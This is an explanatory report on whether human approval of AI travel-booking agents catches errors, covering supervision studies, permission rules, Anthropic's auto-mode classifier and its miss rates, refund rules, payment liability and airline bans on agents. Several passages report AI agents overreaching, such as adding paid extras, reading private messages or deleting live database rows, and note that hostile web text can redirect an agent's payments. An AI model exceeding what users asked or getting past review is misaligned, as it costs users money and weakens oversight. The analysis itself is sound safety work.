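On average, participants avoided the manipulation in 54 per cent of these cases when supervising, compared with 33 per cent when working alone. Only about a dozen people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough. The large improvement for preselected options is encouraging for travel, where a preselected box might add insurance or a seat. Disguised information was much harder to catch, and a hotel can hide a cancellation fee in the same way.

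Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked for approval, as it did before placing an order. Anthropic's testers behaved very differently. Each person in this study supervised only eight short tasks and had nothing else to do during them, so they had less opportunity to get used to the prompts and less to distract them.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants tended to look only at the item or browser tab that the agent had chosen, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones." Participants avoided more manipulation when supervising than when working alone, but they reported noticing none in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when alone.

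The split screen, which showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, made supervision harder. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A traveller might guess that the agent picked a hotel because it was the cheapest, instead of checking whether it was.

Participants often avoided a manipulation by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without needing to know what was wrong. This is a sensible response to a suspicious website, but it could also stop many good bookings, and the study didn't measure how often that happens.

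The results also come from an agent that OpenAI has since withdrawn and from recordings in which participants had no money at stake. Current agents may prompt users at different points. Real booking sites can combine several manipulations on one page, while each site in the study had only one.

### What the rates would mean for 1,000 bookings

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 bookings and 50 are wrong. Two simple formulas give the results of having a person review them:

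wrong bookings that go through = 50 × (1 − catch rate)

correct bookings refused = 950 × false-rejection rate

No study cited here measured these rates for travel bookings, so the following calculation uses rates from other tasks. The low catch rates come from Anthropic's coding prompts, and the high one from the Consent Ledger study of office tasks, in which reviewers with the best interface refused 75.8 per cent of violating requests and 14.2 per cent of legitimate ones.

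| Source of the rates | Catch rate | Wrong bookings that go through | Correct bookings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about 48 | Not reported |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 43 | Not reported |
| Consent Ledger reviewers | 75.8% | 12 | 135 |

A reviewer like Anthropic's testers would stop only seven of the 50 wrong bookings. One like the Ledger reviewers would stop 38 but also refuse 135 correct ones, so only about one refusal in five would be justified.

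If a wrong non-refundable room costs $400 and a false rejection costs $30, as assumed earlier, the Ledger reviewers would prevent about $15,200 in losses, and their false rejections would cost about $4,000.

Review saves less money as agents improve. If only ten of the 1,000 bookings were wrong, the same reviewers would stop eight of them and refuse 141 good ones. They would prevent about $3,000 in losses on non-refundable rooms, but the false rejections would cost about $4,200. With these values, review loses money when fewer than about 1.4 per cent of bookings are wrong, even if the reviewer's time is free.

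In practice, someone who sees one wrong booking in a hundred would probably refuse fewer good ones than the Ledger reviewers did and be more likely to miss the wrong one.

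## Checks that do not rely on reading every prompt

People miss so many errors in approval prompts that travellers need some protection that doesn't depend on careful reading. Standing rules and automated reviewers can stop an agent before it pays. Cancellation rights and a later check against the booking record help only after payment, and only while the mistake can still be reversed.

### Standing rules

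A standing rule is a permission the user sets in advance for a kind of action. "Allow" lets the agent act without asking, "ask" sends the action to the user for approval, and "never" blocks it. Software applies a rule the same way on the fiftieth booking as on the first, so habituation shouldn't weaken it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect ordinary users. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of its 18 actions were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven overreached, for example by adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

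One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group set four rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
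| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach, and most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The gap between rules and approving every action was 20 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between rules and model review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

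The rules did so little because most of them didn't decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Together, the 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 through.
- "Ask" rules returned 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66.

People who judged every action approved 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 67 per cent of the actions that "ask" rules sent back. Selection may explain some of this difference, since the strictest participants could block actions in advance and never saw prompts for them. But it can't explain the lower overall figure, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Participants may have assumed that any request that got past their own rules was acceptable, but the study didn't test this.

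Some of the overreach was also welcome. Of the people who judged every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the approval rates would be 32 and 61 per cent, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Participants didn't always keep to the preferences they had given before the simulation about how an assistant should behave in similar situations. They approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that matched a "never" answer but came up for approval under an "ask" rule. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor indicator of how much overreach gets through.

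The model escalated all seven overreach actions, so the 53.9 per cent measures how well people answered, not how well the model detected overreach. Blocking everything the model escalated would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

"Never" works well when a whole category is unwanted. In this simulation, it would have blocked every attempt to read private data without stopping anything necessary. Only ten of 35 people chose it, but participants couldn't have known in advance that it would block nothing they needed. For spending, "never" would have stopped the insurance and the lounge pass along with the ride. A traveller has the same problem, because an agent that may never spend money can't book the Chicago flight.

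A narrower rule could block all paid extras and require the user's approval for fares, which would stop the $35 seat but not the flight. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules based on a user's repeated decisions. Spending limits in payment schemes are also narrow rules, since a program can check an amount without judging what the purchase is for.

The software has to recognise what kind of action a tool performs before it can apply any rule. Yan built a prototype in which a model sorts tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. With simulated "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. When it asked the user about uncertain cases, the misses fell to 11 per cent and the unnecessary interruptions rose to 7 per cent. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates may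 be lower in everyday use.

The prototype classifies whole tools rather than individual calls, so it can't tell a harmless browser click from a purchase. Participants in the main study didn't encounter these classification errors because Yan had checked the category of every action beforehand. A product that relied on the prototype could offer less protection than the study suggests.

The study also has limits. It lasted about 11 minutes, involved no real money, and included far more overreaching actions than a good agent would attempt. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the 94 people from the original sample gave a similar result. The study tested four broad rules, and narrower ones might work better.

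### Automated reviewers

The automated reviewer in Claude Code belongs to a setting called auto mode. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too. According to Anthropic, the software takes each action through these steps and stops at the first that settles it:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow the action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows every shell command.
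2. It lets the agent read information and edit files in its working folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a second model that decides whether the action is safe and within the user's request.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then reasons more carefully about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The quick decision alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of them, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also raised the share of bad actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

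In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An automated reviewer of travel bookings could make the same mistake by taking "sort out my Chicago trip" as permission to pay.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the results of those calls so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the decision. But this also prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent found an identifier in a search or made it up. A booking reviewer with the same design might receive only a code for the Chicago flight, without its arrival time. It could still block a purchase that nobody requested, but it couldn't detect that the plane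 lands after the meeting starts.

If a user writes "wait until I review", the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so the instruction is lost if the software has shortened the conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for anything that needs a guarantee.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the action doesn't go ahead. Leaving the doubtful cases to a person isn't a very strong safeguard. In Yan's study, people approved 46 per cent of the overreach that a model had escalated to them.

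#### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favoured the automated reviewer, as the experiment with planted commands had. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on its scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database.

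Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Those who chose auto mode may have used it for safer work, but may also have given it longer tasks with more room for harm, so the direction of the bias isn't clear.

Anthropic also included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and only those that its safety systems had already flagged. The percentages therefore depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Suppose auto mode and manual approval each led to ten harmful sessions out of the same total number of sessions. If the systems flagged 417 auto-mode sessions and 159 manual ones, the rates would be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent, even though both modes were equally safe.

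#### Would it work for bookings?

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 proposed bookings were wrong. An automated reviewer with the error rates of Anthropic's earlier classifier would let through eight or nine of those and block about four correct ones. It would do much better than the Consent Ledger reviewers, who would let through 12 and refuse 135.

The rates probably wouldn't carry over to bookings, though. A low rate of false blocks is easier to achieve with a coding agent because most of its actions are plainly harmless, whereas every booking spends money. The 52 bad actions were also cases of overreach, which is a different kind of error from a wrong date in a booking the user otherwise wanted.

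Anthropic doesn't use its reviewer for this purpose. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the browser agent from making purchases in any mode, including the automatic one. For work that involves money, the guide advises users to stay close and review the agent's actions, or consider approving them manually.

### Holds, refundable fares and the 24-hour rule

A traveller who approves the wrong booking may lose little if they can cancel it for free. A hold lets them cancel before paying, and a refundable fare lets them cancel afterwards. For US flights bought from the airline at least a week before departure, the 24-hour rule requires the airline to offer either a free 24-hour hold or a full refund if the traveller cancels within 24 hours of booking. The airline chooses which to offer.

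US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013) adds several details that affect how an agent should correct a mistake:

- The airline must offer a full refund in the original form of payment. It may also offer credit, but it may not preselect it, so an agent that cancels online should choose the refund.
- A customer who cancels and rebooks pays any difference in fare. If the Chicago flight has risen from $430 to $490, correcting the date costs $60.
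- If the price depends on buying a return ticket, the airline can insist that the customer cancel both flights. An error in the flight home may therefore mean giving up a correct flight out.

A card refund can take seven business days, according to the US Department of Transportation, so a traveller who rebooks at once needs enough credit for both tickets.

Some airlines go beyond the minimum. American Airlines accepts cancellations on tickets bought at least two days before departure, and Alaska Airlines on those bought at least one day before, according to Daily Passport. But Southwest's commitment only covers "unchanged" reservations, so an agent that first tries to correct the date could lose the right to cancel for free.

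Travel agencies follow a separate set of rules. Pestronk, a legal columnist for the trade publication Travel Weekly, explains that an agency can void a ticket until 11:59 p.m. on the next business day. For a ticket issued on a Friday or at the weekend, the deadline is Monday night. However, this right belongs to the agency, so the traveller can't insist on it. Many online agencies have no-refund terms, although Daily Passport lists Expedia among those that still offer free cancellation within 24 hours.

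For the Chicago trip, the user makes the request on Thursday 5 November and the flight leaves on Monday 16 November. If the agent buys the ticket at 3 p.m. that Thursday from an airline that offers refunds, the user can cancel until 3 p.m. on Friday. If the user doesn't answer the approval request until Tuesday 10 November, the flight is six days away and the rule no longer applies.

The agent's mistake can also remove the protection. If it accidentally books Monday 9 November, the flight leaves in four days and the airline doesn't have to refund it. If it made the same mistake in the other direction and booked 23 November, the booking would be free to cancel.

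#### What a refundable fare is worth

A refundable fare gives the traveller longer to notice a problem, but it usually costs more. Its value as protection against errors is:

chance that the booking is wrong × share of errors noticed in time × price of the ticket

If 5 per cent of bookings are wrong and the traveller notices every error before departure, refundability is worth an average of $21.50 per booking (0.05 × $430). If the refundable fare costs $60 more, an invented but plausible figure, it is a poor purchase as protection against errors. It would also raise the price of the Chicago trip from $850 to $910, over the user's limit.

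If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the client moves the meeting, refundability is worth about $64.50, slightly more than it costs. No approval gate can prevent the loss from a moved meeting, because the booking was correct when the user approved it.

The free 24 hours make refundability less valuable. If a same-day check catches 80 per cent of errors, the expected loss from the rest is 0.05 × 0.2 × $430 = $4.30. If errors are the only concern, a traveller would do better to check the booking promptly than to pay $60 for more time. But the 24 hours are useful only if a person or program checks the booking within that time.

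### Comparing the booking record with the request

Ordinary software can check a booking against what the user requested and approved. It needs the request as separate fields, such as dates, airports, names, extras and a price limit, along with the approved order. It then retrieves the booking record from the airline or hotel, rather than relying on the agent's own message or log, and lists any differences.

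The table shows what this comparison could reveal on the day of booking, assuming the agent bought the flight at least a week before departure, directly from an airline that offers refunds.

| Fault | Difference in the record | Remedy that day |
|---|---|---|
| Flight on 23 November instead of 16 November | Departure date | Cancel and rebook at the current fare |
| Midway instead of O'Hare | Arrival airport | Cancel and rebook at the current fare |
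| Misspelled name | Passenger | Cancel and rebook, or pay for a correction |
| Unwanted $35 seat | Extras and total price | Cancel and rebook without the seat |
| Missing carry-on bag | Baggage allowance | Add the bag at the airline's price |
| Two tickets after a time-out | Two orders for one approval | Cancel one |
| Payment without a ticket | No ticket number | Contact the airline |
| Return flight cancelled along with the outbound one | No return flight | Ask the airline to restore it, with no guarantee |

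Most of these are faults in carrying out the booking, which an approval gate can miss. For the last one, comparing afterwards may be too late, as it would have been in the Delta case, so the software needs to compare the airline's cancellation preview with the request before the agent confirms.

One comparison isn't always enough, because a booking can still fail after payment. The software should check right after payment, shortly before the 24 hours end, and again before the hotel's deadline for free cancellation. To detect a duplicate, it also has to search for every recent order in the traveller's name, because the first order will look normal by itself.

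The comparison can't catch errors in the stored request. If the model recorded 23 November when the user said 16 November, a booking for 23 November will match the record. Showing the user the stored dates and limits before the search begins would help, and would be needed only once per trip. The comparison also won't reveal that a flight lands after the meeting starts unless the stored fields include the meeting time.

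The comparison can also raise false alarms, for instance when an airline omits a middle name or records an arrival in local time, so the software shouldn't cancel a booking automatically when it finds a difference. Cancelling is itself a committing action, and the replacement may cost more. A message such as "You asked for 16 November, but the ticket is for 23 November" gives the user a specific question to answer. Such messages would also be rare if the agent is reliable, so users would be less likely to get used to dismissing them.

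### Auditing a random sample

Companies that make many bookings can also check a random sample by hand. An auditor compares each sampled booking with the original request, including things that software can't easily judge, such as whether the hotel was suitable. The main purpose is to estimate how often the agent is wrong and to find which errors the automatic comparison misses. An audit protects the travellers in the sample only if it happens before their cancellation deadlines.

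The sample has to be random, because the errors people notice aren't typical. Anthropic drew its 52 bad actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. That set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those than the 17 per cent it missed in the test. A company that counts only travellers' complaints also leaves out the errors that travellers didn't notice.

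Even a small sample is likely to reveal a common fault. If a fraction p of bookings have it, the chance that it appears at least once among n randomly chosen bookings is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5 per cent of bookings, a sample of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one example. At five minutes per booking, checking the sample would take a little over eight hours and cost about $250 at $30 an hour. Checking all of a company's 1,000 monthly bookings would cost $2,500.

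Measuring a low error rate takes much longer. If the auditor finds two errors in 100 bookings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Under the values assumed earlier, human review of every booking lost money when fewer than about 1.4 per cent were wrong. The company would have to audit about 2,100 bookings to show with reasonable confidence that a rate of 2 per cent is above that threshold. At 100 bookings a month, the audit would take 21 months, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

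Auditors can also become careless when nearly every booking is correct. The company can measure this by adding records with known errors to the sample, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. If the auditors find eight of ten planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too, and the company should raise its estimate of the error rate to account for them.

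## Who bears the loss when an error goes through

If nobody notices a wrong booking before the cancellation deadline, who bears the cost depends first on whose agent made the mistake. A traveller misled by an airline's own assistant has a complaint against the airline. If the traveller's own agent picked the wrong date, the airline received a valid order and did what it was paid to do.

### When the seller's agent is wrong

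*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, is the best-known decision on a seller's agent. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy.

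Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link didn't help Air Canada either, since customers have no reason to know which of two pages is accurate.

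Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on that statement, and a resulting loss. At the bereavement fare, the two flights would have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, so Air Canada owed the difference between that and what the passenger had paid, which was C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

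Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada ruling isn't a court decision. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without producing them, so an airline that did produce them might have a better defence. Still, an airline that has to answer for its chatbot's description of a fare could hardly disown a cancellation carried out by its assistant, like the one in the Delta case. That traveller might have more trouble proving what she had asked for.

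### When the buyer's agent is wrong

Suppose the user's own agent pays $430 for a flight on 23 November when the user wanted one on 16 November. The user might ask the bank to treat the payment as unauthorised. US law has separate rules for bank accounts and credit cards.

Regulation E covers bank accounts and debit cards. The eCFR text defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or access code to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. Someone who lends a colleague a debit card for a $20 lunch and finds a $200 charge therefore has no claim against the bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal alert from June 2026, applies the same reasoning to AI agents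 that exceed their instructions.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The limits on what a customer can lose come from eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* for bank accounts and from CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* for credit cards. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator.)

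| | Bank account or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that makes a payment the customer's responsibility | Actual | Actual, implied or apparent |
| Separate exception for someone who was given access | Yes, until the customer notifies the bank | No |
| Customer's maximum loss if the payment is unauthorised | $50 or $500 for a lost or stolen card, depending on how soon the customer reports it, and possibly more after 60 days | $50 |

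Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct would lead an outsider to believe that another person may use the card. State or other applicable law determines whether it exists, according to a 2004 appeals court decision on FindLaw. In that case, an employee of an architecture firm had used its American Express account without permission. Rogers (2004), writing for the court, held that the firm had given the employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying the charges after receiving the statements. A traveller who pays month after month for unwanted extras bought by an AI agent could end up in a similar position.

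These rules predate AI agents, and the word "person" fits them badly. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an agent is neither. Customers could argue that the exception for a person who was given access therefore doesn't apply, but they would probably still bear the loss. The protection itself covers only transfers by a "person other than the consumer", so if the agent isn't a person, the bank can treat its payment as the customer's own. The bank could also argue that the customer gave access to the company running the agent, which is an organisation.

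Fraud is less clear-cut. Dayen's *The Smallest Regulations Can Make a Big Difference* describes 2021 CFPB guidance that counts a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricked the consumer into sharing account details. This should help someone who gave a password to a fake agent. The outcome is less certain if the customer chose a genuine agent and hostile text on a web page later made it send money to a thief.

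Mondaq considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled, but Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that the nominee declined to say at a Senate hearing in November who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer. Mondaq's view seems safer to plan around for an ordinary booking made for the wrong date.

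A customer who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge. Mondaq notes that cardholders can do this for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and that the seller usually bears the loss if they succeed. But an airline that flies on 23 November has delivered what the agent ordered, so the traveller's case would be weak.

### What the banks' new terms change

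In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and move money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that from 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms instead treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. A similar Chase clause takes effect on 1 January 2027. Citibank also holds customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

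These clauses may change less than they appear to. Regulation E lets an agreement reduce a consumer's liability below the legal limits but not raise it above them, so a bank can't rely on its own terms to make a customer pay for a transfer that is unauthorised under the regulation. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that such warnings don't automatically make customers responsible for every loss. When an agent merely books the wrong flight, the new terms lead to much the same result as the old rule.

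The banks have reason to worry because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks just like the customer and leaves no separate record, so the bank can't later tell which of them made a payment. Agents could also move savings to accounts that pay more interest, and the National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said his bank was working with AI companies to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank would then require human approval even if the agent's own rules did not.

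### Claims against the company behind the agent

If the bank and the airline don't have to pay, the user may try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Mondaq describes this as the main open question. No US statute deals with it directly, so a court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Someone whose Chicago flight lands after the meeting starts could argue the same if the agent knew about the meeting.

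An approval record can help either the user or the company. If the request showed 23 November and the user accepted it, the user will struggle to blame the company. If it showed 16 November and the agent then bought a ticket for the 23rd, the record is good evidence against the company. Mondaq advises providers to record what the customer reviewed and when, and to ask for confirmation of unusual amounts or sellers. Following the card networks' rules can protect a provider from network fines, but customers can still sue.

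Companies can also choose to cover losses. Meta offers free cover of up to $1,000 per claim on purchases through its Muse agent, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. That limit would be enough for the Chicago trip if the cover extends to the agent's own mistakes. Link leaves the risk of such mistakes with its customers.

### Undoing a mistake under electronic-transaction law

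The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system undo the transaction, on these conditions:

- The system gave the individual no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other side and says they didn't intend to be bound.
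- They take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other side asks.
- They haven't used it or benefited from it.

Suppose someone who wants one hotel room types 11, and the hotel's system charges the card without showing the order for review. The customer could undo the booking, and the hotel can't take away this right in its terms. The hotel can avoid such reversals by adding a confirmation page, so the law gives sellers a reason to build their own approval step.

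The section is much less useful if an agent makes the error. It refers to an error "made by the individual", and it isn't clear that an agent's wrong click counts. Another section of the Act lets two automated systems form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Most booking sites also show a summary before payment. If an agent clicks through this page, the user's opportunity to correct the order has probably passed, even if the user never saw the page.

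Without this protection, the user has to rely on the seller's terms and the ordinary law of mistake, which is generally less favourable when only one side made the error. If the user notices the error in time, cancelling a US flight under the 24-hour rule is far simpler.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the quality of human oversight more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency towards automation bias.

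Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since explaining it to students in Skitka's study reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could provide every control it lists and still have overseers who approve most errors.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

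Even then, Article 14 would not cover an ordinary booking agent, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include arranging travel, filling a calendar or paying for a hotel. An agent that assigned work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits could be high-risk. For most consumer bookings in Europe, the rules on payment authentication matter more.

### United's ban and JetBlue's reply

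Approval doesn't protect the traveller if the airline refuses to deal with agents. CBS News reported that United Airlines, in a statement on 11 November 2026, warned of the risk of unintended purchases and said that sharing account credentials with outside assistants could expose sensitive information.

United also cited regulation. According to the longer quotation in O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*, a human has to acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. This is a reason to keep agents out of check-in, but not to stop them from buying tickets.

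Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that agents need written permission to search or book on United's website or app, and that the rules extend to travel agencies. The requirement applies even if a person supervises the agent or approves its actions. Under its contract, United will now cancel bookings by AI agents without notice, although it will honour those made before 11 November. A user could check and approve every detail of a United flight and still lose the booking because an agent made it.

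It isn't clear how often this will happen. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, United hasn't explained how it detects agents, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had found relatively few bookings by them. Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks* notes that United also plans to direct customers to assistance if an agent does something they didn't intend.

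The policy also bans unauthorised agents that only search united.com for fares and never receive a password, so security doesn't fully explain it. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman." The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United probably also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated searches.

JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, replied the same day at a travel conference. He understood the fear that AI companies would eventually charge airlines for bookings, and said JetBlue also prefers to sell directly. But he said that if customers think agents are a better way to book, "we need to figure out how to meet them where they are" (CNA, *JetBlue president says airlines should follow customers' lead on AI booking agents*).

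Delta and Southwest let approved agents help travellers find or book flights if the traveller signs in to finish the checkout with the airline, according to AFAR. The traveller then sees the airline's own page before paying, which also leaves little doubt about who made the purchase.

### How an approver can absorb the blame

Having a person approve a booking at the last step may make that person responsible for errors without making the booking safer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear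 plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, and help agencies and vendors justify flawed systems while shifting responsibility to frontline staff. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

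The same could happen with bookings. In the earlier example, 50 of an agent's 1,000 bookings were wrong, and reviewers like Anthropic's testers stopped seven of them. Suppose each wrong booking costs $400, and the company behind the agent has to compensate users only for those they didn't approve. Without an approval gate, the company owes $20,000. The gate prevents $2,800 in losses and moves the other $17,200 from the company to its users.

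The company would have a strong incentive to add the approval gate but little to make it work well. A vague request such as "Book the hotel?" would protect the company almost as well as a detailed one, unless courts considered what information the request had included.

### Approval as consent

Green's argument is about officials who check decisions about other people. A traveller who approves a booking is spending their own money, so the approval is also consent. Even an agent that never made a mistake would need permission to buy a $430 ticket for someone who had only asked the price.

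Consent matters even if the user is bad at finding errors. The user may refuse a correct booking because the meeting looks likely to move, or because $850 now seems too much for two nights in Chicago. A catch rate doesn't count these refusals, because the agent made no error. An automated reviewer might catch more wrong dates than the user would, but it can't decide whether the user still wants to go.

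It makes sense to ask the user before a large payment, but their approval doesn't justify making them bear every loss that follows. People can consent only to what they had a fair chance to understand. Someone who accepts "Book the hotel?" has agreed to book a hotel, but hardly to pay a $240 cancellation fee that the request didn't mention. A user's fiftieth approval of the day is also weaker evidence that they considered the request than their first.

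It would be fairer to divide losses according to what the approval request showed. The user could bear the cost of a choice that the request presented clearly and accurately, such as an expensive room. The company could bear the cost if the request left out an important term or gave the wrong date, or if the agent bought something other than what the user approved. The company would then have a reason to write better requests.

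Some cases would remain difficult. If a request accurately shows that the flight lands at noon, and the user approves it after forgetting that the meeting starts at ten, both the user and the company had the chance to notice the conflict. The company's share of the loss should probably be larger if the agent had access to the calendar.

The case for consent is also much weaker when the approver isn't the person who pays or travels. An office assistant who approves forty trips a day for colleagues can't decide whether they still want to go. That approval is useful almost entirely for the errors it catches, and if the assistant takes the blame for the errors it misses, Elish's description fits well.
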